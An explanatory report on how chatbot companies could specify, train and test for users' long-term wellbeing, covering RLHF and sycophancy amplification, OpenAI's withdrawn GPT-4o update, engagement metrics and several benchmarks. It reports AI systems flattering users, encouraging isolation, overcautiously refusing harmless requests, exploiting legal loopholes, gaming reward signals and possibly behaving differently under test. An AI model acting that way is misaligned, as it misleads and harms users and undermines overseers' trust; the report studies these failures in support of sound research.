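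Disagreement fell by 72% to 95%, a large drop for such small edits. But one model gave all 12 readings, so the result shows the new wordings are stable across reading strategies, and different models might still disagree about them. The researchers also acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the author of a principle meant.

The first three revisions show how that can go wrong. Each turns a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but the change seems substantial for at least the first principle. A soup recipe complies with the revised version because it doesn't condone torture, but it doesn't oppose torture, as the original required. The revision probably removed much of the disagreement by dropping the part of the duty that people could disagree about.

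The same process could easily turn "support the user's wellbeing" into "do not damage the user's wellbeing". Judges would agree more often, but without saying so, the company would have given up on supporting the man who asked for help finding two people to call. That suits a company that wants only the weakest goal, but a company that wants more has to check each revision against the original aim and accept some disagreement among judges to keep it.

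Anthropic's 2026 constitution addresses a gap that He and colleagues identified in the older list of short principles. Courts can consult records of what legislators were trying to do, but the list came with no such record. The constitution supplies part of one by explaining its reasons. OpenAI's public log of changes supplies another part, because readers can see what the company added, removed or moved to a different level.

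### A procedure for drafting

A company could write its wellbeing goal in five steps.

1. **State the aim and how strong it is.** For example: "Never work against the user's long-term wellbeing to keep him talking. Help him with goals he sets for himself. If his own words suggest serious isolation, mention it once." The three sentences cover not undermining wellbeing, supporting it on request, and a mild form of promoting it unasked. A draft that just uses the word "support" would leave the model to choose between them.

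2. **Set the limits.** The drafters should write down what the chatbot may not do in pursuit of the aim, such as lying, locking an adult out without his prior consent, or refusing lawful help because it disapproves of his choice. They should also state when the clause doesn't apply. Someone who asks for a drug dosage or a line of code should get it without a question about his evenings.

3. **Add example cases, including hard ones.** Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have answers that several principles already dictate, so they teach nothing about difficult cases. An example in which a chatbot declines to beg a lonely man to stay has this weakness. A better pair would set the lonely man, who has mentioned for weeks that he sees nobody, beside a man whose wife died on Tuesday and who wants to talk at two in the morning. The chatbot should raise the question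 of other people with the first and keep the second company. The drafters should explain why, and describe a bad answer on each side, one that neglects the user and one that nags him.

4. **Put the aims in order.** A workable order for this clause starts with immediate danger to life, then the law and honesty, then the user's informed choices about his own life, and only then the chatbot's suggestions about what would be good for him. The text should mark which parts he can switch off. He should be able to stop the suggestions, but not the ban on manipulating him.

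5. **Name who decides doubtful cases.** During a conversation, the chatbot has to decide by itself, so it needs a default. Outside emergencies it can ask the user what he wants, and if it is still unsure, choose the less intrusive response. Afterward, a named group should review the cases on which judges split, publish its decisions with reasons (and without users' private details), and follow them in similar cases until it explains a change. Kolt and colleagues describe early research on such collections of past decisions, which adapt the legal practice of reasoning from precedent. If the same doubt keeps coming back, Kaplow's arithmetic applies and the group should write a rule. The group should include people from outside the company, because its own staff would otherwise be interpreting a promise that limits what the company can earn.

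## Training a system towards the goal

A specification doesn't change how a chatbot behaves until the company trains a model on it. Training needs a signal, usually a score that goes up when the model does better. A rule like "when a user says good night, don't ask another question" is fairly easy to score, because another model can read the transcript and check. Nobody has a good way to score whether a user will be better off next year, so much of chatbot training still relies on what people like in the moment.

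### How RLHF turns choices into behavior

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps:

1. The developer trains a language model to follow instructions.
2. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model. This is a second language model, altered so that it reads a message and an answer and outputs a single score, *r*.
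3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume that a person comparing answers A and B picks A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)).

The probability that a rater chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 88% if A scores two points higher. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

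In the third step, a chatbot that simply chased the highest score could end up writing nonsense that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best the chatbot can do under this penalty:

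new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*r*/β).

The formula follows from the fact that *r* − β log(new/old) must be the same for every answer at the optimum. Otherwise, the chatbot could do better by shifting some probability to an answer where this quantity is higher. The smaller β is, the further the scores can move the chatbot from its starting point.

### How a modest preference becomes a habit

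When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. If a company trained a model on those choices, and the other two styles split the rest evenly at 22.7% each, the sycophantic style's score would be higher than each of the others' by ln(54.6/22.7), or about 0.88. If the starting model used each style a third of the time and β were 0.2, training would multiply the odds of sycophancy against each of the other styles by exp(0.88/0.2), or about 80. The trained model would be sycophantic about 98% of the time.

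The real split was slightly uneven. The test statistic that Ibrahim and colleagues report implies that 125 people chose one of the other styles and 102 chose the remaining one. With those counts, the result depends on β as follows:

| β | Share of sycophantic answers after training |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 97% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9% |

At β = 1, the model flatters about as often as people chose flattery. At lower values, it flatters nearly everyone, including the 227 people who preferred something else.

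This is an illustration and not a forecast for any product. It assumes that:

- The choice model extends to three options, and one set of scores describes everybody.
- The scores depend only on style. Real raters also reward accuracy and clear writing.
- Training reaches the exact optimum.
- People's choice of which chatbot to continue with, after a short conversation, is the same as a rating of its answers.

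The result also depends on how often the model flattered people before this stage of training. With the same gap of 0.88 and β = 0.2, a model that started at 10% would end at 90%, while one that started at 0.1% would end at about 7%. A developer can therefore make the final rate much lower by removing flattery before this stage.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added signs that the user believed a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

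They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On the questions where the reward model favored agreement, choosing from more answers made the winner more likely to agree with the user. On the other questions, it made agreement less likely. So training on approval doesn't always produce flattery, and on most of these questions it would have pushed a model toward the truth. But a rater could look up the correct answers to these questions. When the lonely man says that his sister never cared about him, a rater has no way to check, and agreeing with him sounds kind.

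Checking one reward model against another won't necessarily reveal a flaw they share. Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. When they trained a chatbot with one reward model, its score from the other stopped improving after about 150,000 samples, which exposed quirks that only one model had. But if all the raters liked flattery, that preference would appear in both halves and the check would miss it.

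### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that flattery gets worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They haven't tested this, but chatbot users who give a thumbs-up are rating answers to their own messages.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Lambert mentions that the chatbot encouraged a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

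A forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company's fuller account named several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have tipped the balance towards sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's statement that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

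A small shift in the weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 below a frank one, and the users' ratings score it 0.9 above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.22 lower overall. If the two signals have equal weight, it scores 0.20 higher. With β = 0.2 and two answers that were initially equally likely, the model would flatter people 25% of the time with the first weighting and 73% of the time with the second. These numbers are invented, but they show how a signal that is useful at a low weight could change a model's character at a higher one.

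OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the sycophantic model. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article on the episode, the company had told testers to look at tone and style but hadn't explicitly asked about sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a trial comparison had liked it. That result was unsurprising because OpenAI had trained the model to be liked.

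OpenAI has since revised its tests and its Model Spec to address emotional reliance and the pursuit of immediate approval, but these changes don't show how much users' ratings now count in training.

### Learning from what people do

A company could ignore ratings and watch how people behave, inferring that the man values the conversation if he stays for two hours. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how this inference can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. It describes a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad, but the guest was hoping that somebody would take the chips away.

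Their model, which they designed for social media, splits a user into two selves. The impulsive self takes the next item whenever it appeals. The reflective self gets to decide only when the impulsive one isn't interested, and the model counts only the reflective self's benefit. For the lonely man, each item could be one exchange with the chatbot. Four numbers describe his evening:

- *v* is the average value of an exchange to him while he still wants to talk.
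- *W* is the value of whatever else he could do with that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each exchange, that his reflective self wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an exchange tempts him into another one regardless.

On average, he has 1/(1 − *q*) exchanges that he wants, each worth *v* − *W*, and then *p*/(1 − *p*) exchanges that he doesn't want, each of which costs him *W*. This gives

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

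length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose *W* is 1 and *v* is 1.5, and the company tries several versions of its chatbot.

| Version | *q* | *p* | Average exchanges | Benefit to him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Stays worthwhile for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| As tempting as he will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

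A company that sees only the length of his sessions can't distinguish the version that gives him a benefit of 7 from the one that gives him 1. If it keeps making the chatbot more tempting, his sessions get longer until his benefit reaches zero, and beyond that point he quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever versions differ only in how tempting they are, the version people use most leaves them with no benefit.

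Tempting content may also be more enjoyable on reflection, in which case use and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. A hedonist would object that the model gives no weight to the impulsive self's pleasure. On the other hand, the model assumes that the man knows what an average visit is worth to him and stays away if that value is negative. If months of conversation have changed what he wants, he might keep coming back long after the chats have started to make his life worse.

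Companies that run recommendation algorithms have already tried to solve this problem. Denton and colleagues recount that companies first optimized their systems for clicks, views and likes. Researchers and companies then realized that these often didn't match what was good for users in the longer run, so they switched to optimizing for "long-term value". In practice, they mostly measured this by whether people stayed engaged or kept coming back. Denton and colleagues say that such measures often fail to address addiction and weakened relationships, and can make them worse.

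Kleinberg's model suggests that retention is a weak measure because it shows little more than that a user's benefit hasn't fallen below zero. The man with a benefit of zero returns every night, just like the man with a benefit of 7. Some platforms have asked users directly about their wellbeing, but Denton and colleagues consider the measurement problem unsolved. A chatbot company that announced it was training for long-term wellbeing, then measured it by renewed subscriptions, would be repeating the mistake.

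### One result for thousands of replies

Even if the company measures the right thing and asks the man after six months how his life is going, it can't tell which of the chatbot's replies helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. At 60 replies a night, the chatbot has sent him almost 11,000 by then, and his answer is a single number that also reflects his new job, a call from his sister and the end of winter. Anderson and colleagues argue that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the time horizon grows, so training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful, such as approval.

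Effects on wellbeing are much easier to measure for whole versions of a chatbot than for individual answers. By the usual statistical standards, a company that randomly assigned users to two versions would need about 400 people in each group to detect an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations in wellbeing, and about 6,300 to detect one of 0.05. A popular service could recruit either number. But a six-month trial would yield only one comparison, while reinforcement learning needs scores for a huge number of individual answers.

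Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to bridge this gap, at increasing cost. The first is to score each reply for behavior that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective, or offering comfort without endorsing the user's version of events. Researchers would still have to show that these behaviors lead to better outcomes in chatbot conversations.

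A more expensive method is to train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out, and to reward or penalize the chatbot according to how much each reply changes the prediction. If the predicted outcome rises from 40 to 46 after one reply and drops to 43 after the next, the chatbot gets +6 and then −3. These rewards add up to the overall change, so the chatbot gains nothing by upsetting the man and then cheering him up again. The method spreads credit for a late result over many replies, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a good result. The predictor can also be wrong, and a chatbot trained against it for long enough will tend to find the conversations that the predictor overrates.

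The most expensive method is to compare entire conversations, or months of them, and prefer those that left people with less regret. This avoids having to work out how much each reply contributed to the outcome, but it requires many long conversations with known outcomes.

### Asking people later

Companies could measure some of those outcomes with follow-up questions. Anderson and colleagues want users to be able to opt in to brief questions days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would use the answers first for evaluation and later, if they prove valid, for training. Asking later could correct at least one error. The appeal of warm chatbots faded during the month-long British trial, so a company that collects ratings only in the first session will overestimate how much people like warmth.

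The people who reply to a follow-up may not be typical, because those who regret using the chatbot may have deleted it. A more worrying problem is that a chatbot can raise a man's scores either by helping him make friends or by persuading him that he doesn't need any. Training on his scores rewards both equally, and persuading him is probably easier. The example of Bob and the conspiracy theories has the same problem, since Bob also gives high scores by the end.

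Follow-ups also require the company to keep sensitive records of what each user said and how their life went afterwards. Anderson and colleagues accept this objection and want companies to collect as little as possible, but they reply that companies already train on engagement, which may well affect people's lives, without auditing the effects. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks the current approach is neutral, but it won't reassure a user who doesn't want the company to know that he is still lonely when it follows up.

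*RLHS* (2025) avoids the wait by simulating outcomes. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows raters a plausible result of following a piece of advice before they rate it. For the accountant, a rater might read that she resigned, sold two more paintings and ran out of money in the ninth month. An answer that praised her talent would then look much worse than it did on the day. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, models trained this way served users' interests significantly better than models trained on immediate feedback, and users stayed highly satisfied.

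This is the most encouraging result among the alternatives, because it shows that usefulness and satisfaction don't have to conflict when raters can see consequences. But the method depends on how accurate the simulation is. It is fairly easy to simulate a budget running out, and much harder to simulate what a year of evening conversations does to a friendship. *RLHS* warns that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with many stages. If a language model writes the simulated futures and overestimates how much comforting people helps, raters will reward comfort for benefits it won't bring.

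### Training on written principles

Developers can also replace many of the human ratings with a model's own judgments of whether an answer follows the specification. Lambert quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic describing a version of this called character training. Researchers write down a trait, and the model generates messages where the trait is relevant, writes several answers to each, and ranks the answers by how well they show the trait. Researchers then check closely how each trait changes the model's behavior.

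A principle can penalize flattery even if most raters enjoy it, so Shapira and colleagues see their results as evidence for methods in which a model ranks answers by written principles. But that model has usually been trained on human preferences itself, so it may favor some of the same things the raters do. It may also apply a principle differently than its writers intended, and it still mostly judges one answer at a time.

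Training on a trait can also change how a model talks more than what it does. In an example from Lambert, researchers trained versions of a small open model to be sarcastic, caring, casual, protective or poetic, then asked each one where to buy steroids. All of them declined, as the original model had, and the caring one gently suggested healthier approaches. A company that trained its chatbot to care about people's long-term wellbeing could similarly end up with one that sounds caring but still agrees with everyone. Laukkonen and colleagues add that training on a fixed set of principles suits general rules of conduct better than deep personalization, which is a drawback when people's needs differ so much.

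### Limits instead of a target

All of these methods give the model a measure to maximize, and a model that maximizes an imperfect measure will tend to exploit the measure's flaws. The alternative is to train it to be helpful in the ordinary way, within limits such as a cap on how often it coaxes people to stay. Anderson and colleagues want explicit limits like this on unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouraging people to escalate conflicts.

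*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that negative constraints are structurally superior to positive preferences. A rater choosing the better of two answers must reduce a complicated judgment to one choice, and answers that agree with the user get rewarded because agreement looks like quality. The paper concludes that no amount of preference data can fix this. That seems too strong, given that the reward models favored the truthful answer on most of Shapira's questions. People who label answers as harmful can be biased too, and some would mark a frank remark about the man's drinking as cruel. But there is a good practical case for limits, because people can recognize a chatbot begging someone to stay more easily than they can tell what a good life is.

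Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts it from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. In the example of the three chatbots, if the other two styles had equal scores, the penalty would be 0.88, the size of the gap, and the model's rate of sycophancy would stay at one third, where it started. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the model's other behavior as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in training. They cite an earlier experiment in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy.

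The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult because people often convey agreement through what they emphasize or leave out. It also requires knowing that the user is wrong, which a developer can check for a trivia question but usually not for a claim about the user's sister.

Limits can also make a chatbot worse. Lambert recalls that in 2023, some models trained to avoid harm refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, a routine way to stop a program. Similarly, a clumsy limit on encouraging isolation could make a chatbot list support groups when the man whose wife died on Tuesday wants to talk about her.

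Developers can also limit how far a model drifts from its usual assistant manner while it is running. Lambert describes research that found a direction in a model's internal numbers separating this manner from the characters the model can play. In a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, the model drifted away from its assistant manner. When the user eventually asked whether it could be just the two of them forever, the model said it wanted that too. When the researchers reran the model with a limit on the drift, it said that it was glad to be a confidant, but that it wasn't healthy for the user to withdraw from everyone else. The limit can't remove problems that belong to the assistant manner itself, such as a tendency to flatter, and setting it too strictly can make the model less capable.

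Limits are enough for a company that wants only to avoid undermining its users' wellbeing. A company that supports people on request also needs a target, which the user supplies. If the man wants to have two people he could call, and wants this by summer, the company can ask him in June, with his permission, whether he has them, and reward the chatbot if he does. This produces only one result from months of conversation, and a chatbot trained on enough such results might learn to steer people toward goals they were going to reach anyway. The company could reduce that risk by recording the goal in the man's own words before the chatbot says anything about it.

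## Testing whether the goal is met

After training a chatbot, a company has to test whether the chatbot follows its specification and whether users' lives improve as a result. Testing for legal compliance is simpler, because the company only has to check behavior and can take the standard from a statute.

### Compliance tests

To test compliance, researchers put an AI system in a situation where it could break the law, decide which rule applies, and judge whether the system broke it. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, on commercial jobs such as choosing the main photograph for a company's web page. Half of the 200 photographs came from the US National Park Service and were free for anyone to use. The other half came from a commercial picture library. The researchers matched the photographs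 for appearance, so the only reliable way to tell them apart was to open each file's copyright notice. An agent failed if it submitted a copyrighted photograph.

The 11 models in the test, the newest from December 2025, had average failure rates between 28% and 49%. The 176 people who did the same jobs failed about 31% of the time. When the instructions said to respect copyright, people almost never failed, but even the best models failed in about 10% of runs. In roughly 45 of the 100 agent failures that the researchers read, the agent had never opened the notice. In some others, the agent treated the photograph as already cleared because it was in the project folder.

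Newer models do better when a rule is clear and breaking it is costly. *Business Arena* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace that fines agents for trading without the required approvals. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalized violations, while a weaker model, MiniMax M2.5, averaged 22.7.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents act legally in six areas of European law, including data protection and consumer protection. The agents receive harmless-looking requests that they could carry out legally or illegally, and a program compares their commands with a list of unlawful ones. The best of seven 2025 models acted legally 55% of the time and the worst 38%. Giving one model the text of the relevant law made almost no difference. These mechanical verdicts are easy to check, but to get them the researchers mostly had to restrict the agents to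 a few fixed choices.

### Where legal verdicts become unclear

These verdicts are clear partly because the researchers picked clear cases. Hui and colleagues considered only American law and left out fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which used harder material, three legal experts read each excerpt of technical documentation and judged whether the AI system it described complied with the EU's AI Act. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The paper calls this moderate and suggests that legal judgment is partly subjective. Testers would also disagree about whether a system complied with New York's ban on flattering minors.

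Testers also have to decide which jurisdiction's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the places where the system operates, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. For example, from July 2027, a seventeen-year-old Californian who reopens an old conversation while visiting New York may be using a feature that is lawful in California but not in New York. The tests also need regular updates because legislatures keep changing the rules.

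An AI system can also pass a legal test by finding a loophole. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models searched old versions of real regulations for ways to gain an outsized payoff while nominally complying. The researchers checked whether the models had found gaps that regulators later closed. In one example, company insiders set up a schedule for selling their shares just before an earnings announcement. A test based on the old wording would have passed this strategy. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) similarly found that when a user's ambiguous request conflicts with a model's other instructions, models tend to pick the reading that suits those instructions.

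A legal test can conflict with a test of wellbeing. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tests chatbots that support family caregivers, and automatically fails those that violate an Illinois statute on AI and mental health. On Madad's reading of the statute, "you should try therapy" is a treatment plan, so a chatbot fails if it says this, even though many wellbeing tests would reward it.

### From an expert's idea to a score

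*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) was designed to test a very wide range of behavior that might affect users' wellbeing. Suppose an education expert believes that chatbots should help people make their own decisions. That is too vague to test, so the researchers turn it into a metric, which is a specific behavior that someone can look for in a transcript. For example, the chatbot might invite the user to weigh the options by their own priorities. An AI model drafts the metrics from experts' submissions and existing benchmarks, and the researchers' own experts revise them. The finished set has 809 metrics. A chatbot passes 460 of them by showing a desirable behavior and the other 349 by avoiding a harmful one.

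A second model writes three scenarios for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the chatbot to choose. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the learner for up to six exchanges, with private instructions to press for a direct answer. At the third exchange, it might mention that enrollment closes soon. Every chatbot faces the same pressure at the same point, though the simulated learner adapts its wording to the chatbot's replies.

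The researchers then use GPT-5.6 Luna to classify whether the behavior occurred in the transcript, without specifying whether the behavior counts as good or bad. The metric requires the chatbot to invite the learner to think through the choice between the two courses, so a neat comparison alone wouldn't pass. With six conversations per metric and ten models, the researchers collected 48,540 conversations.

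The chatbots showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behavior in 53.1%. Their scores varied much more for avoiding harmful behavior, with GPT-5.6 Terra at 68.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash at 29.8%. The weakest area was learning and skills, where the average chatbot avoided harmful behavior in 16.3% of conversations. In one conversation in this area, a simulated student under deadline pressure asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline, and the chatbot ended up supplying the whole essay.

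One transcript resembles the lonely man's situation. A simulated user complained that their sister had responded to their stress with unwanted advice, and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood them better than she did. The model first explained that an AI system doesn't understand people the way a human does, but when the user pressed, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation." A reviewer who read only the first reply would have passed the model.

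Some of the scores may reflect the metrics more than the chatbots. One metric tests whether chatbots avoid inviting the user to continue the conversation, and they passed only 1.7% of the time. If a courtesy like "let me know how it goes" counts as an invitation, most polite people would fail too. Every model failed every time on a group of metrics about intruding on users' plans, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to check those metrics before blaming the models. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the judge and one of the ten models tested, and it came second overall, so an independent judge would be more convincing.

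### How far to trust the AI judge

Nineteen outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the 809 metrics. The majority of experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of cases. Two judges who guess on a yes-or-no question will often agree by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If chance agreement is 50%, then κ is (0.833 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.67, which matches the reported figure. This means the AI judge's agreement was about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

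The experts agreed less with one another. On the four metrics that several of them rated, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.121 to 0.538, compared with 0.651 for the legal experts in *AIReg-Bench*. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it fits the suspicion that people find it harder to agree about wellbeing than about law. The experts disagreed most about whether a chatbot had helped someone learn step by step. When experts disagree that much, the majority may be wrong even if an AI judge always matches it. The reviewers thought the example conversations tested the metric properly in only 20 of 33 assessments, and were unsure about ten more.

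### Caregivers who want the wrong treatment

Clinical guidelines make health advice easier to test because they often supply the right answer. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) presents 450 cases, based on guidelines and professional reference works, in which someone asks how to care for a child, an older parent or an animal. Each case has a recommended action and an inferior one. An AI model played the caregiver for up to five exchanges. The researchers kept the medical facts the same but varied what the caregiver wanted and how the caregiver talked. In one case, a baby is spitting up and the parent wants an acid-suppressing medicine that the baby doesn't need.

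When the caregiver asked a neutral question, all but one of the models gave appropriate first answers in at least 88% of cases. The researchers then took the cases each model had answered well and counted how often it gave inappropriate advice within five exchanges. Models sometimes did so even when the caregiver had no preference, so those conversations served as the baseline. A caregiver who wanted the inferior option raised the failure rate by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points above this baseline, depending on the model. Emotional pressure, appeals to authority and similar conversational styles had much less effect, adding 2.0 to 6.9 points on average when the caregiver didn't ask for the inferior option.

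Most failures came after the first answer, so a test of single answers would have missed them. When a caregiver wanted the inferior option, Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 7.1% of cases on its first answer, 42.0% after one follow-up and 70.2% by the fifth exchange.

An AI model judged these conversations, but two medical trainees who independently reviewed 60 of them also found more failures when the caregiver wanted the inferior option. The simulated caregivers were persistent, so real parents who accept the first answer will probably get better advice than the simulated caregivers did.

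The study also reveals a gap in most wellbeing goals, which cover the user but not other people affected by the user's choices, such as a baby whose parent is giving it medicine. In a set of eldercare cases, the models gave in about as often when an adult child wanted the inferior option as when the patient did, although only the patient was choosing for themselves. A company that writes "support the user's wellbeing" into its specification and tests only for that could miss this problem.

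### Why a good score doesn't prove that users are better off

ImpactBench's conversations last six exchanges, while the lonely man has had thousands. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that tests with prepared crisis messages miss how a chatbot responds to vulnerable people over a long period. They found that in extended conversations GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while the companion chatbot Replika kept asking questions and staying present. Both chatbots might pass a short test, even though the experience of using them for a year could be very different.

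Test conditions can also make chatbots look better or worse than they are. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested the models through the interface that programmers use, so their results don't cover the memory, settings and safeguards of the finished products. Their simulated users were also designed to provoke failures, so the failure rates don't show how often chatbots misbehave in ordinary use.

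Even a perfect record of a chatbot's behavior wouldn't show how its users' lives were going. Suppose the chatbot suggests that the man ring his old colleague, and a tester gives it full marks. The score would be the same whether the colleague was delighted, the colleague didn't return the call and the man felt worse, or the man ignored the suggestion. In the British advice trial, most people followed the chatbot's advice without any measurable benefit.

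Experts can try to predict which advice will help. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people who give advice at work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counselors, to rank replies to 50 requests for help with self-discipline. They ranked replies from AI models above the most popular human replies on Reddit, and by a wider margin when asked which would help most in the long run. But nobody checked what happened to the people who had asked for help. In a second study, human replies polished by an AI model came first for overall quality, while polished GPT-4o replies came first for long-term benefit. If a small change in the question changes which replies rank first, a company shouldn't rely on such predictions without following up with real users.

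### Asking people how their lives are going

Psychologists have several established questionnaires for measuring wellbeing.

| Questionnaire | What it asks | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Whether people agree with five statements, such as that their life is close to their ideal | 1 to 7 for each statement, for a total of 5 to 35 |
| PERMA-Profiler | 23 questions, mostly on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment (whose initials spell PERMA) | 0 to 10 for each question, averaged within each area |
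| UCLA Loneliness Scale | 20 questions, such as how often people feel that they lack companionship | 1 to 4 for each question, for a total of 20 to 80 |

Zhang and colleagues used a broader questionnaire, the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, in their year-long study of Character AI users. Each questionnaire reflects a view about what makes a life go well, so the choice of questionnaire partly determines what a company finds.

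Chatbots can make the results of these questionnaires misleading. If the lonely man counts his chatbot as company, he can truthfully say that he rarely lacks companionship, and his loneliness score will improve even if he never sees anyone. Researchers therefore also need to ask how much time users spend with other people, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Satisfaction scores can also rise because people have come to expect less, or fall because they have come to expect more, as may have happened in Ibrahim's trial of flattering chatbots.

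An overall average can hide a decline in one area of wellbeing. If the man's PERMA score for positive emotion rises from 5 to 7 while his score for relationships falls from 6 to 4, his average stays the same, even though the company should worry about that change. The company should therefore report each area separately. It should also measure sleep and physical health, since none of these questionnaires covers either in much detail.

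Who asks and when also matters. The man might not want to disappoint a chatbot he is fond of, so a separate survey will probably get franker answers. *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, a blog post by amandango, describes a trade-off between following people for years, which is ideal but difficult, and testing models' behavior, which is easy but requires evidence that the behavior is linked to wellbeing. As a compromise, the post proposes that people rate the effect on their wellbeing after each conversation. These ratings would be easy to collect and might expose some unpleasant products, but the man would rate his chatbot highly every night because he feels better each time he logs off.

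### Dropout and attribution

Only 37% of the original users answered the second survey by Zhang and colleagues. Dropout on this scale could distort a survey's result. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for a year. Half end up better off by 0.5 standard deviations and half worse off by the same amount, so the average change is zero. If 50% of the first group and 30% of the second answer the final survey, the company will hear from 250 people who are better off and 150 who are worse off. Their average change will be an improvement of 0.125 standard deviations.

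A company also has to show that its chatbot caused any change it finds. The surest way is to assign people at random to two versions of it and follow up everyone, including those who quit. Otherwise, if a frank version drives unhappy people away and a flattering one keeps them, the frank version's remaining users will look happier even if it helped nobody.

### How many people a trial needs

The smaller the effect, the more people a company needs to detect it. Suppose it assigns *n* people to each of two versions and compares the groups' average wellbeing. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*), which is the typical size of the error caused by chance. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

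If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all trials would miss it. To detect it 80% of the time, which researchers call 80% power, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting *d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*².

Detecting a difference (*d*) of 0.20 requires 392 people per group, while detecting a difference of 0.05 requires about 6,270. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of *d*, so an effect a quarter of the size requires sixteen times as many people.

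The company can run the trial with fewer people if it measures everyone's wellbeing at the start. Much of the variation between people at the end of a trial was already there at the beginning, and adjusting for the first score removes some of it. If the first and last scores have a correlation of *r*, the company needs only 1 − *r*² times as many people. With a correlation of 0.74, the number needed falls from 392 to about 177. Subtracting each person's first score from their last instead would require about 204.

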